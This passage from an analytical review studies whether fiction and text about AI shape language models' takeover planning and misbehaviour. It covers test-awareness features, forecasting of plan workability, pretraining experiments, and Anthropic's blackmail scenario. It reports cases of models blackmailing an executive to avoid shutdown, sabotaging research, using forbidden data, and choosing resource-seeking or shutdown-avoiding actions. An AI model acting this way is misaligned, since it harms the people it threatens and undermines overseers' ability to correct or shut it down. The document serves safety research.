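The readings are also somewhat related to behaviour. The lightly trained models defended about 7% of claims with readings one standard deviation below average, and about 27% of claims with readings one standard deviation above average.

For premise 3, that right angle is probably the study's most useful result. It means that a model's activations can contain both what Darwin would have accepted and something close to what is true, and that a simple probe can tell them apart. The same is probably true of a general in a thriller, but the main results concern historical people. Fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and Saruman, appear only among the additional controls.

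The small changes found by Sturgeon and colleagues are hard to reconcile with the reversals found by Lampinen and colleagues. The studies used different models and probes, but the results may also differ because of what came before the test. A prompt about Darwin establishes who is speaking but doesn't mention most of the test statements. In the conversation about chakras, the assistant had already made claims about the subject of the test questions. If this explains the difference, telling a model that it is a rebel general would barely change how it represents a scheme internally, while twenty turns of claiming that the scheme is going well could change this a lot. Running both procedures on one model would help test this explanation.

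### Familiar fiction and new inventions

A model's training data probably mentions a famous story many times, often in text that calls it a story, but contains no such text about something just invented. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, compared the two cases in 21 models. The familiar statements came from well-known fiction, such as the claim that the city of Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean, and the unfamiliar ones used made-up words, as in "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates."

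In the test of behaviour, they put 100 statements of one kind in front of a question about whether some ordinary true statement was correct. They then counted retractions, which are true statements that the model had accepted before and no longer did:

retraction rate = (true statements retracted) / (true statements accepted before)

The made-up statements generally caused more retractions than the familiar fiction, and the rates were often above 50%. Dies and colleagues couldn't inspect the training data, so they used how they had built the statements to infer which were familiar. They checked that differences in spelling patterns could not account for the whole effect.

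A takeover plan that a model has just written is new, even if each of its parts comes from an old film. Tests on famous fiction may therefore overstate how well a model would separate its own inventions from fact. The made-up place names are an extreme case, though, and a model might have less trouble with a new plan in ordinary words.

In an older experiment on how models treat things they have invented, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024, *Shared Imagination*) had 13 models write multiple-choice questions about concepts that do not exist, in 17 subjects from physics to law. The model that wrote each question gave four options and named one as correct. Other models then tried to answer. They should have scored about 25%, since there was nothing to know, but on average they picked the "correct" option 54% of the time. The score was 86% when the model writing the question had first written a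 paragraph about the concept, although the models answering never saw that paragraph. The researchers tried 340 of the questions themselves and did much worse than the models.

Some of the models objected. Claude 3 Opus answered only 44% of the questions that another model had written directly, but 87% of those based on a paragraph. When the paragraph-based questions included a fifth option, that the concept doesn't exist, the models chose that option much less often than they recognised the paragraph as fictional when asked whether it described a real concept.

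Zhou and colleagues conclude that models can often identify invented content when asked but fail to use this ability in another task. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a whole paragraph gives more clues than a short question does. The standard prompt also told the models to give only an answer, which might lead them to guess, as a student might in an exam. Still, a request for a takeover plan is much more like the short question, because few users will also ask whether a secret protocol in the plan exists.

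### Internal features for staged scenes

Anthropic has found signs of a similar distinction in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a widely used assistant. Its *System Card* (2025) compares an early version of the model with the final one. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many "features", each of which ideally responds to one kind of content. They then looked for the features that had strengthened most on tests designed to tempt the model into misbehaving.

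Several of these features respond to fake or invented material. One responds to false statements and made-up terms, another makes the model more likely to produce words such as "fictional", and a third responds to text that looks machine-generated. In one set of tests, the researchers measured the features only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about being tested could not have caused the increase. The features hardly changed on ordinary documents.

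To test whether these features affect behaviour, the researchers suppressed them by pushing the activations the opposite way. They did the same with directions built from pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario." In over 80% of 100 staged scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 normally remarked that it was being tested, and it misbehaved in none. Suppressing any of the chosen directions made such remarks less common. Suppressing some of them also made the model misbehave, in at most 8% to 9% of scenarios, but suppressing others did not. Suppressing ten random features produced no misbehaviour.

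The effect varied between tests. Misbehaviour rose from zero to a few percent in scenarios about sabotaging research but stayed at zero in those about financial crime. In longer simulated tasks, suppressing the feature for fake or suspicious content had some of the clearest effects. In one task, the unmodified model refused to use personal data marked as off limits. With the feature suppressed, it used the data and noted that this broke the rules.

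Information about whether a scene is staged can therefore affect what a model does as well as what it writes, but how it does so is less clear. Anthropic points out that recognising a test might simply remind a model of its principles, and that the chosen directions might combine information about tests with information about good conduct. A large push along these directions can also degrade a model's reasoning. Anthropic stopped training on prompts that resembled these tests for Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, and suppressing similar directions in that model had little effect on misbehaviour. The stronger effect in Sonnet 4.5 may therefore have come partly from its training.

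These features would probably be active when a request for a takeover plan reads like a test or a film. They could make a model refuse, or they could make it play along because nothing seems to be at stake, which some people suspect is why models resorted to blackmail in staged tests. The features would not improve the plan in either case.

### Recognising fiction and finding the bad step

Whether a text is fiction and whether the scheme in it would work are separate questions. An accurate history of the German plot of July 1944 consists of true statements about a plan that failed. A well-researched novel may describe a sound plan that nobody ever tried. A perfect truth probe would give the history high readings and the novel's events low ones, even though the novel's plan is the better one. Researchers also train truth probes on settled facts, whereas the steps of a new plan are claims about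 the future.

Knowing that a scheme comes from a thriller is still some evidence that it has bad steps, but it doesn't show which ones. In the earlier scheme, two of the twelve steps are bad. A model that knew only that would have to give each step a one-in-six chance of being bad. If it replaced two steps at random, it would have a 1-in-66 chance of picking both bad ones, because there are 66 ways to choose two steps from twelve.

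The two abilities also affect different terms in the earlier equation for average workability. A model that recognises fiction could avoid it when a user asks for something realistic, which would lower f, the share of its plans that follow fictional patterns. The workability of those plans, w₁, would stay the same until the model could also find and replace their bad steps.

The evidence for the first ability is fairly good, at least when the text is familiar or clearly labelled, though models don't always use the ability. It should help more with human takeovers, where a model can use the factual record, than with machine takeovers, which have no factual record.

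## How well models judge whether a plan would work

A model that recognised fiction perfectly would still have to judge whether a plan would work. Carrying out a plan is the surest way to test it, but nobody should do that with a takeover plan. Researchers have instead studied this kind of judgement in harmless subjects, mainly research projects and forecasts of news events, where people later learned the outcome.

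### Research ideas before and after the experiments

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, compared experts' ratings of research ideas before and after the ideas were carried out. In an earlier study, experts had read ideas for research on language models, some written by other experts and some by a program built on the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and had scored the program's ideas higher. Si and colleagues then randomly assigned ideas to 43 researchers, giving 24 of them one of the program's ideas and 19 a person's. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments, and each wrote a short paper on the results. Another 58 experts, who did not know where the ideas had come from, scored the finished projects.

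| Average score out of 10 | People's ideas, before | People's ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The quantity of interest is the change in score for the same ideas:

gap = (score after the experiments) − (score before them)

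Effectiveness scores fell by 1.88 for the model's ideas and by 0.05 for people's. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly further on all four measures. The model's ideas also ended with lower average scores than people's, but with only 43 projects, that difference could easily be due to chance.

The argument from fiction is about this kind of gap. The score before the experiments roughly measures how well an idea reads, and the score afterwards roughly measures how well it works. Someone who had picked projects by the earlier score would have favoured the model's ideas and gained nothing. Across individual ideas, the two scores were in most cases only weakly correlated, and for excitement about the model's ideas the correlation was moderately negative.

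Si and colleagues looked for the reasons in the reviewers' comments. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work and judged how interesting it would be if it did. Afterwards, nearly all of them considered the measured results, and many noticed problems they had missed in the written proposals, such as a need for a lot of computing power or the lack of a comparison with earlier methods.

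Some of the model's ideas were also impractical. Six called for panels of human judges, such as native speakers of several languages, and the researchers replaced these with automatic scoring to save time and money. The use of native speakers had been a main reason reviewers were excited about one of these ideas. Leaving out all six ideas did not change the conclusions, so these substitutions explain only a small part of the gap.

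Fiction is unlikely to have caused the gap. Novelists leave out the same kind of practical work, but these ideas were all about prompting techniques, and hardly any novels are. Research papers are a more likely cause, because scientists seldom publish methods that failed, so the papers a model is trained on mostly describe successes. If that is right, a model trained without any thrillers might still write takeover plans that seem more workable than they are.

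The model in this study dates from 2024, and newer ones may write more practical ideas. Human readers judged the ideas, and the study did not test whether a model could have picked out the weak ones itself.

### Predicting which idea will work

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They took pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two methods for getting around a model's safety training, and asked language models which idea had done better on a set of benchmarks. Each of the 1,585 test pairs included at least one idea published after the models' training data ended.

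GPT-4.1 got 51.9% of the pairs of ideas right, even with a program that searched older papers for relevant results. OpenAI's reasoning models, o1 and o3, did about the same or slightly better. Wen and colleagues describe this as no better than random guessing, but they asked about each pair twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. Flipping a coin for each answer would score only 25%, so the models may have had some useful information.

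Wen and colleagues then trained GPT-4.1 on the results of 6,000 earlier pairs, and its score rose to 77%. On 45 pairs about language processing, the trained system got 64.4% right and a majority vote of five experts got 48.9%, a difference of only seven pairs. Choosing the best expert on each topic after seeing the answers raised the human score to 60%. Unlike the trained system, the experts were often misled by ideas that used complicated mathematics but turned out not to work. The system also scored 63.6% on unpublished ideas from the execution study.

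The improvement with training is relevant to premise 3, that models do not separate what reads well from what would work. GPT-4.1 may already have contained much of the relevant information, and training may have led it to use that information. The same training raised the older GPT-3.5 Turbo only from 45.0% to 53.7%, so the 6,000 examples were not enough by themselves.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found a similar pattern. Gemini 2.5 Flash struggled with the task without special training, while trained versions of two open models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, matched or beat GPT-5 on recent ideas from fields they had not trained on.

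*SciPredict* (2026) asked frontier models, with web search turned off, to predict the results of natural science experiments from papers published after March 2025. Human experts answered the same kind of question and rated how feasible each prediction was. The experts were right on 80% of the questions they rated most feasible and on 5% of those they rated infeasible. The models' ratings were not a reliable guide to their accuracy, so someone who used such a model to check a plan would have trouble knowing which of its answers to trust.

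### Forecasting real events

Models have done much better at forecasting the news. ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute, uses questions about events that have not happened yet, so no model can have read the answers. It compares models with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of several AI systems, including some from xAI and Google DeepMind, was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, combines forecasts from several language models with automated searches for recent information.

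On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal cup on the forecasting site Metaculus for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AI systems took second and fifth place. The questions included whether any American state or EU country would restrict building data centres and how much Brent crude oil would cost. One man in Texas built the winning bot, and he estimated that he had spent less than 150 hours on it. AI systems had improved quickly. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that a bot using Gemini 2.5 Pro came 37th of 551 in the summer 2025 cup, and one using Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring 2026 cup.

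The people who enter the cup are not necessarily the best forecasters, so Metaculus also compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), the latest comparison, found the professionals ahead by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Four of the ten professionals still scored higher than every individual bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the professional team had led by 20.03 points.

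In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasts, objected to the claim of parity on ForecastBench because all the human forecasts came from a single round in 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that grows less reliable over time, and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) raises an objection that matters more for judging plans. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and the forecasters can see the current price or crowd estimate. Always answering 50% scores 50 on the benchmark's index.

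| Forecaster, on market questions | Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's best system | 76.6 |

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price they had seen. None did demonstrably better once Dominus allowed for the number of entries tested, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. The baseline models cannot search for news, so 51.5 probably understates what a good system could do without the price. But a takeover plan that a model has just written has no market price or crowd forecast, so a high place on the leaderboard doesn't show how well a system would judge it.

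### Conjunction errors

When the question is simple, current models rarely commit the conjunction fallacy, which is giving two events together a higher probability than one of them alone. When *OptimismBench* (2026) tested this in English, Gemini Flash 3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 never made the error, Claude Haiku 4.5 made it 5% of the time, and Mistral Large 10%. In other languages Haiku's rate went as high as 15%. This is an improvement on GPT-4, whose probabilities for related events broke the rules of probability in much the same ways as people's do, according to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025).

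The same models did much worse on a test of quantities. If a question changes only in an amount, such as a dose, the probability should move in a predictable direction. Each of the five models moved it the wrong way in 28% to 33% of cases. The modal difference vectors were also weak on quantities. Because schemes depend so much on quantities such as time, this weakness may matter more than the conjunction fallacy.

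Memory may also explain some of the success on conjunctions. The puzzle about Linda the bank teller appears in many textbooks, and a model can learn the answer without learning the rule. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested a decision model called Jev on the original and an edited version of a similar question. Both versions asked whether a person was more likely to have a certain job, or to have that job and belong to an activist group. Jev answered the original correctly all 500 times and the edited version wrongly all 500 times.

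*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) changed the puzzle so that the description of Linda states that she is active in the feminist movement. The question is whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or active in that movement, and the answer is in the description. The researchers call o1's solution an example of "reasoning delirium". These two examples, from two models, don't establish how common the problem is.

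A judge can also obey the conjunction rule and still badly overrate a long scheme. Suppose that a judge puts each step of the earlier twelve-step scheme at 90% instead of 80%. The judge's estimate for the whole scheme is

0.9¹² ≈ 0.28

while the true figure is about 0.07. The estimate falls with every added step, as the rule requires, but it ends up four times too high. Tests of the conjunction fallacy would not detect this error.

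### Plans that nobody can simulate

Some people doubt that AI systems could learn to plan a takeover, because nobody could check their plans. A chess program can improve by playing millions of games against itself, since the rules determine what each move does and who has won. Real-world plans have no such rules, and each step or countermove can be anything people are able to do. Nobody has a large collection of ambitious plans labelled with their results. Collecting one by experiment would be far too slow, and a simulation good enough to replace the experiments would have to predict how people respond to any action, which is the ability the system was supposed to learn.

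The execution study gives some idea of how much work experiments take. Its 43 small projects took about 4,400 hours, even though each had a clear measure of success and nobody was trying to make them fail.

The reply is that good forecasters ask how often similar attempts have succeeded and which conditions would all have to hold, and seldom simulate anything. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives a harmless example. Some philanthropists had started a project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold, and the writer asked a system made by the company FutureSearch whether such infections in the United States would halve by 2040. After five minutes of reading, the system put the chance at 7%.

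The system gave four reasons for its figure. More than 200 viruses cause colds, and fifty years of work on vaccines has failed. The project's timetable left little room for trials and approval. People would probably not use a daily nasal spray against a mild illness, and nobody measures colds well enough to prove that they had halved. The system assumed that the project had to overcome all four obstacles. If they were independent and the odds of overcoming each were even, the chance of success would be about 6%. The figure is therefore reasonable given this approach, though nobody will know before 2040 whether the project succeeds.

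*Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, argues that this approach suits machines. Their judgement is generally worse than a person's, but they can work out a historical base rate (how often something has happened in similar cases) for almost every part of a question. The essay also says that the machines sometimes misapply probability or are overconfident.

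Forecasters show that rough judgement is possible without simulation, which weakens the sceptics' argument. Exact checking may well be impossible, but even an imperfect judge can change which plans someone chooses from a large set. The forecasting results still don't transfer directly to plans, because most forecasting questions ask whether something will happen. Judging a plan means answering a conditional question:

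workability = P(success | someone carries out the plan)

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them, about a year before the essay appeared. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement and thought AI systems were still behind the best superforecasters.

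Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead, because people don't carry out plans at random. About half of recorded coup attempts succeeded, partly because plotters usually wait until their chances look good. A forecaster who applied that rate to a plan written by a model would be assuming that the model's user had the plotters' inside position and good timing. The forecaster needs to know how much the plan itself would contribute to success, and ordinary records seldom separate this from the circumstances in which people chose to act.

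The Forecasting Research Institute is studying this problem with Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build rival civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play it out many times, which gives them the real distribution of outcomes. They can then compare an AI system's ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts. The game is much simpler than a country, but its rival players do react.

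### Rare events with an opponent

Forecasters earn trust through scores, and scores say little about very rare events. The usual one is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If the true chance is q, a forecaster who says p does worse on average than one who says q by

(p − q)²

If an event has a one in a thousand chance, a forecaster who says five in a thousand loses an average of only 0.000016 points per question. Chance variation is so much larger that the difference would take about 1,000 independent questions to reach twice its standard error. In general, if the true probability is q, detecting a fivefold overestimate this way takes about 1/q questions. Enough coups have happened to estimate how often ordinary ones occur, but no machine takeover has happened.

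Most forecasting questions with known answers are unlike the question of whether a plan would work. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* pointed out that they were disproportionately about the near future and about data series such as prices. The Metaculus Cup covers only about the next four months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate on 38 near-term questions from a 2022 tournament about threats to humanity, so their record gives little reason to prefer either group's estimates of the catastrophes themselves.

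Many forecasting questions involve opponents, as in elections and wars, and ForecastBench takes some of its questions from ACLED, a database of political violence. But the people on each side rarely respond to the forecast itself. A takeover plan has to survive being discovered by people who want to stop it, and if it copies a method that worked before, they may have prepared for that method. Past success rates can then overstate the chances of plans that resemble past successes.

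Base rates can also be too low when circumstances change. Astral Codex Ten reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year. In summer 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems (famous unsolved questions in mathematics) by the end of the year, which the essay counts among their failures. Some experts regard these underestimates as one large correlated error that may not continue. If it does, forecasters would tend to underrate takeover plans that depend on more capable AI.

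Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) may provide a closer test. Bright Line Watch surveys political scientists about the health of American democracy, and it has published forecasts from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch alongside those of experts. Comparing the forecasts with what happens should show how well AI systems judge political conflict, though most such events fall far short of a seizure of power.

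A judge that relies on base rates can be accurate about a group of plans and still be useless for choosing among them. If one in a hundred of a model's takeover plans would work, a judge that gave every plan a 1% chance would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't pick out the ones that would work. The experiments with pairs of research ideas directly tested the ability to choose the better option, and models without special training did badly. A current model is therefore more likely to be right when it judges that a takeover plan would probably fail than when it picks the better of two such plans.

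## What models take from stories about takeovers

A language model may be able to identify a plan as likely to fail and still write it. Its output depends first on the kind of document the prompt seems to belong to, and in a thriller, a colonel's scheme goes ahead whether or not it is a good one. Stories could give a model the steps for its schemes, or the expectation that someone in its position would scheme at all. Researchers have found much better evidence for the second.

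### How a prompt selects a genre

A formula makes the earlier idea of a weighted mixture more exact. If x is the prompt, y a possible continuation and g a genre, such as thriller or office memo, then

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, g) × P(g | x)

where the sum runs over all the genres. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a genre depends on how common it is and how well the prompt fits it:

P(g | x) ∝ P(x | g) × P(g)

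Suppose that 2% of a corpus is thrillers and the rest is office documents. A prompt describes an executive who is having an affair, a computer system that reads his email, and an order to shut the system down at five o'clock. If each detail is eight times as common in thrillers as in office documents, and the details are independent, the whole prompt is 8³ = 512 times as likely in a thriller as in an office document. The probability that the text is a thriller rises from 2% to 91%.

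So fiction can be rare in a corpus and still determine the answer to a particular prompt. The share of plans that follow fictional patterns, f in the earlier equation for average workability, must depend heavily on how the request is worded. A dramatic set-up makes a dramatic continuation more likely, and a request laid out like an audit report should make one less likely.

Real models can only approximate this calculation. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) propose that models combine the prompt with a learned prior, and that the prior matters most at the start of an answer, when the prompt still leaves a lot open. They tested this by giving Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) a list of 64 random numbers from a distribution with a mean of 10 and asking it to continue the list. The first number it added averaged −1.9,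 and later ones moved towards 10. When they gave it 64 numbers it had produced itself, the first addition averaged 9.4. Qwen 2.5 had a smaller bias of the same kind.

This experiment didn't involve genres. In its number task, the model's own output brought it closer to the right answer. If the account also holds for prose, a model's first paragraph strongly influences what follows, because it becomes part of the prompt for the next one. A dramatic first paragraph would then be more likely to keep the writing dramatic than to improve it.

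Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes how a model given a prompt that resembles a story about a scheming machine may continue as that machine because doing so fits the pattern, even if the model doesn't "want" anything. The broader worry, which researchers call self-fulfilling misalignment, is that text about AI systems misbehaving helps make them misbehave.

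Alex Turner, who argued that claims about "most plans" depend on the planner, told Transformer that the idea was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thought the mechanism was probably real. He had noticed that many kinds of model misbehaviour closely match ones people had already described online. The match could also arise because the writers predicted correctly, or because researchers mostly find what they expect to find.

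### What a small model learned from novels

Roland and So tested what novels add to a model's training. They trained one version of BERT on 2 billion words of Wikipedia and another on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 500 million words of novels. BERT fills in missing words instead of continuing a text, so they hid words one at a time and counted how often each version guessed correctly.

On novels that neither version had seen, the Wikipedia version got 54% of the words right and the version with novels got 66%. On new Wikipedia articles, the Wikipedia version was slightly ahead, by 65% to 63%, but the version with novels still did better on a couple of dozen words, including "you", "she", "him", "know", "want", "could", "something" and "eyes". The version with novels did particularly badly on some first names, such as Michelle and Ronnie. A pronoun usually refers to someone the text has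 already introduced, so Roland and So concluded that the model had learned from novels to keep track of people through a text.

They then looked for the passages in the unseen novels where training on fiction had helped most, and kept the top passage from each of fifty authors. Every passage had more than one character, and nearly all came from a turning point or climax. In one, a woman in a hospital bed sees a man clench his jaw and realises that he wants to argue.

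The two versions also generated different kinds of sentences. Those from the Wikipedia version were about parliamentary elections, chart positions and the number of eggs in a nest. About half of those from the version with novels contained dialogue. In one, a speaker interrupts another to ask, "wait. our man died?"

These novels mostly taught BERT about people, what they want and how they behave when a lot is at stake. It seems to have learned more about motives than methods, though a list of the words on which it improved would hardly show whether it had learned how to run a conspiracy. The novels were compared with an encyclopaedia, so forum posts might have taught BERT the same pronouns.

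BERT is also a small model from 2018. The version that Roland and So copied has about 110 million parameters, and it isn't built to write plans. Their experiment is better evidence about what novels contain than about what a current model does with them.

### What text about AI does to a model's choices

Tice and colleagues tested whether text about AI changes how a model expects an AI to act. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each and varied only the text about AI. One model was trained on ordinary data, and another on data without the documents that matched the blocklist. Others were trained with extra machine-written documents in which AI systems behave badly or well.

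The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions. Each question describes a situation, such as designing one's own successor, and offers two actions. The misaligned action goes against what the AI's developers want but would help the AI gain resources, avoid being shut down or protect its own goals. For 2,671 of the questions, the researchers had generated documents about similar situations, an average of about 2,800 per question for each kind of behaviour. They generated none for the other 1,503, to see whether any effect carried over to them.

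| Percentage of misaligned choices | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions | Matching questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 45 | 40 | 34 |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31 | 22 | 28 |
| Misalignment documents throughout | 51 | 40 | 21 |
| Misalignment documents in a last stage only | 74 | 68 | 43 |
| Alignment documents throughout | 9 | 6 | 9 |

Post-training is the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. The last column gives results with a prompt telling the model that it is a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

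Filtering out text about AI made misaligned choices less common, and adding documents about well-behaved AI systems reduced them much further. Spreading documents about misbehaving AI systems through all of training had a weaker effect, raising the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 51% on the matching questions and leaving it unchanged on the held-out ones. But adding a tenth as many of these documents in a short final stage raised the rate on the held-out questions from 40% to 68%. The timing of such documents in training may therefore matter more than their number.

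With two options, random guessing would produce the misaligned choice half the time. The model trained on ordinary data therefore chose good behaviour only slightly more often than chance, and the one at 51% chose each option about equally often. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of the six-point difference between these two models may be due to chance.

After post-training, the model trained on text about misbehaving AI systems throughout pretraining made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary data. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour might make it easier to train away. The model exposed to it only late still made misaligned choices 43% of the time. Training on alignment documents had the most lasting benefit, although post-training did not further reduce that model's rate of misaligned choices.

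None of these questions requires planning, because both actions are already written out and the model answers with a single letter. A model that chose to make its successor secretly loyal to itself would get the same score whether or not it could plan how to do so. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their measures "reflect propensities rather than execution".

The main results also can't isolate the effect of fiction, because the blocklist removed a lot of non-fiction and the added documents imitated research papers and news articles as well as stories. In a side experiment, Tice and colleagues used only stories. Some were old novels with an AI added, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a cheerful and loyal AI companion. These stories worked much less well than the other documents about good behaviour.

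The researchers offer several possible reasons. Stories use many tokens on scenery and plot, and these stories seldom involved stakes as high as those in the questions. A small model may also be unable to apply what a friendly machine does on a raft to a decision about its own shutdown. If these reasons are right, stories about wicked machines might also have less influence than essays about them, at least in small models.

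### Anthropic's blackmail tests

Anthropic had better results with stories while investigating why its models resorted to blackmail. In a fictional scenario it published in 2025, an AI system with access to a company's email learns that an executive named Kyle is about to shut the system down and is having an affair. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Kyle in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

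Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered several explanations for such behaviour. Anthropic might have accidentally encouraged it while training Claude to be helpful and harmless, or it might have spread from training on other tasks. They mainly blame a gap in safety training. Nearly all the safety training for the Claude 4 models used ordinary chats, but in the blackmail test the model uses tools and acts alone. They suggest that when its safety training doesn't cover a situation, Claude falls back on what it learned from its original training text, treating the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and doing what it expects an AI in such a story to do.

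Some evidence comes from a related test in which the model can sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a different, randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude, though it still misbehaved quite often as Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think another name separates the model from the character that Anthropic trained to behave well.

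They then tried to change how the model predicts an AI will behave. They used synthetic document fine-tuning, which is further training on machine-written documents that resemble ordinary training text. The documents were 14 million tokens of clearly fictional stories about an AI that follows Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think and behave. They trained a base model on the stories and then on ordinary chats, and compared it with one trained only on the chats. The model trained on the stories misbehaved significantly less in Anthropic's tests, though the stories were not about blackmail.

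A larger collection of documents about the constitution, together with positive stories, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The models were experimental and had little chat training, so these rates don't apply to any released Claude model.

When Kutasov and colleagues added about 12,000 stories to the other documents, rates of blackmail and other misbehaviour fell by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations, and the narrator described how the AI thought through its decision and handled its emotions. The researchers don't know which of these features mattered, and concede that any stories about kind and ethical AI systems might have worked.

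This is good evidence that fiction can change what a model attempts in a situation unlike anything in the stories. It is harder to explain why the stories Tice and colleagues used had so little effect. Anthropic's models were presumably much larger. Its stories also explained the AI's reasons at length, while the AI in the altered novels was often a minor character.

### The case against science fiction

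Showing that new stories improve a model's behaviour doesn't show that old stories caused the bad behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues say only that the model "most likely" learned its expectations of AI from science fiction.

In a post on X, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts*, Anthropic said it believed that "the original source of the behavior was internet text that portrays AI as evil". That description covers essays, forum posts and research papers as well as fiction. Ars Technica narrowed it to science fiction in its headline, *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). The Next Web found Anthropic's explanation plausible but thought it hard to say whether it was complete.

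Another of Anthropic's remedies shows why a remedy's success is weak evidence about the cause. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on 3 million tokens of chats in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives careful advice. This reduced the average rate of misbehaviour on three tests from 22% to about 1%. Training on situations like those in the tests took about 85 million tokens to match that result. The chats weren't stories about AI characters, so by the same reasoning one could attribute the blackmail to a lack of ethical advice in the training data.

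The effect of the name may also have other explanations. Safety training may have tied good behaviour to the word "Claude", so any other name would weaken that behaviour, whatever replaced it. The replacement might come from the many stories about human blackmailers.

The model might also have derived a reason from its goal. Kutasov and colleagues quote reasoning from a model with the goal of serving American interests, which concluded that being shut down would end its ability to do so and that it therefore had to use what it knew about the affair. A science-fiction writer who commented on Transformer's article made the related objection that fictional machines resist being switched off because resisting is reasonable from the machine's point of view, and that real machines would resist for the same reason. Rob Bensinger's argument about plans that gather resources and remove threats rests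 on the same idea. If that idea is right, both the stories and the behaviour follow from having a goal, and deleting the stories would not be enough to prevent the behaviour.

A direct test would compare two large models with the same safety training, only one of which had been trained on stories about hostile machines. Nobody appears to have published such a test. The filtered model that Tice and colleagues trained comes closest, but it was much smaller, its training data excluded far more than stories, and it only had to answer multiple-choice questions. Researchers could also check whether internal features for fictional material, like those Anthropic found in Claude Sonnet 4.5, are active when a model decides to blackmail someone.

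Any new test would also need a new scenario. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran the blackmail test and a corporate espionage test on models from several companies and found no harmful actions in 48 responses. With so few responses, the true rate could be as high as about 6%. The paper attributes the result to layers of safeguards and calls for harder and less public scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues avoided part of the problem with public scenarios by experimenting on models whose original training ended before Anthropic published the test.

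### Motives from stories, methods from elsewhere

A model can attempt blackmail in the test without having learned a method from fiction, because the inbox contains the secret and the name of the person to threaten, and the model can already send email. The blackmail rate counts threats whether or not they would have worked. A real executive might confess to his wife or show the message to a colleague, and a threat from the email system would be a good reason to switch it off. A model that had learned only how machines behave in films could therefore still have a high blackmail rate.

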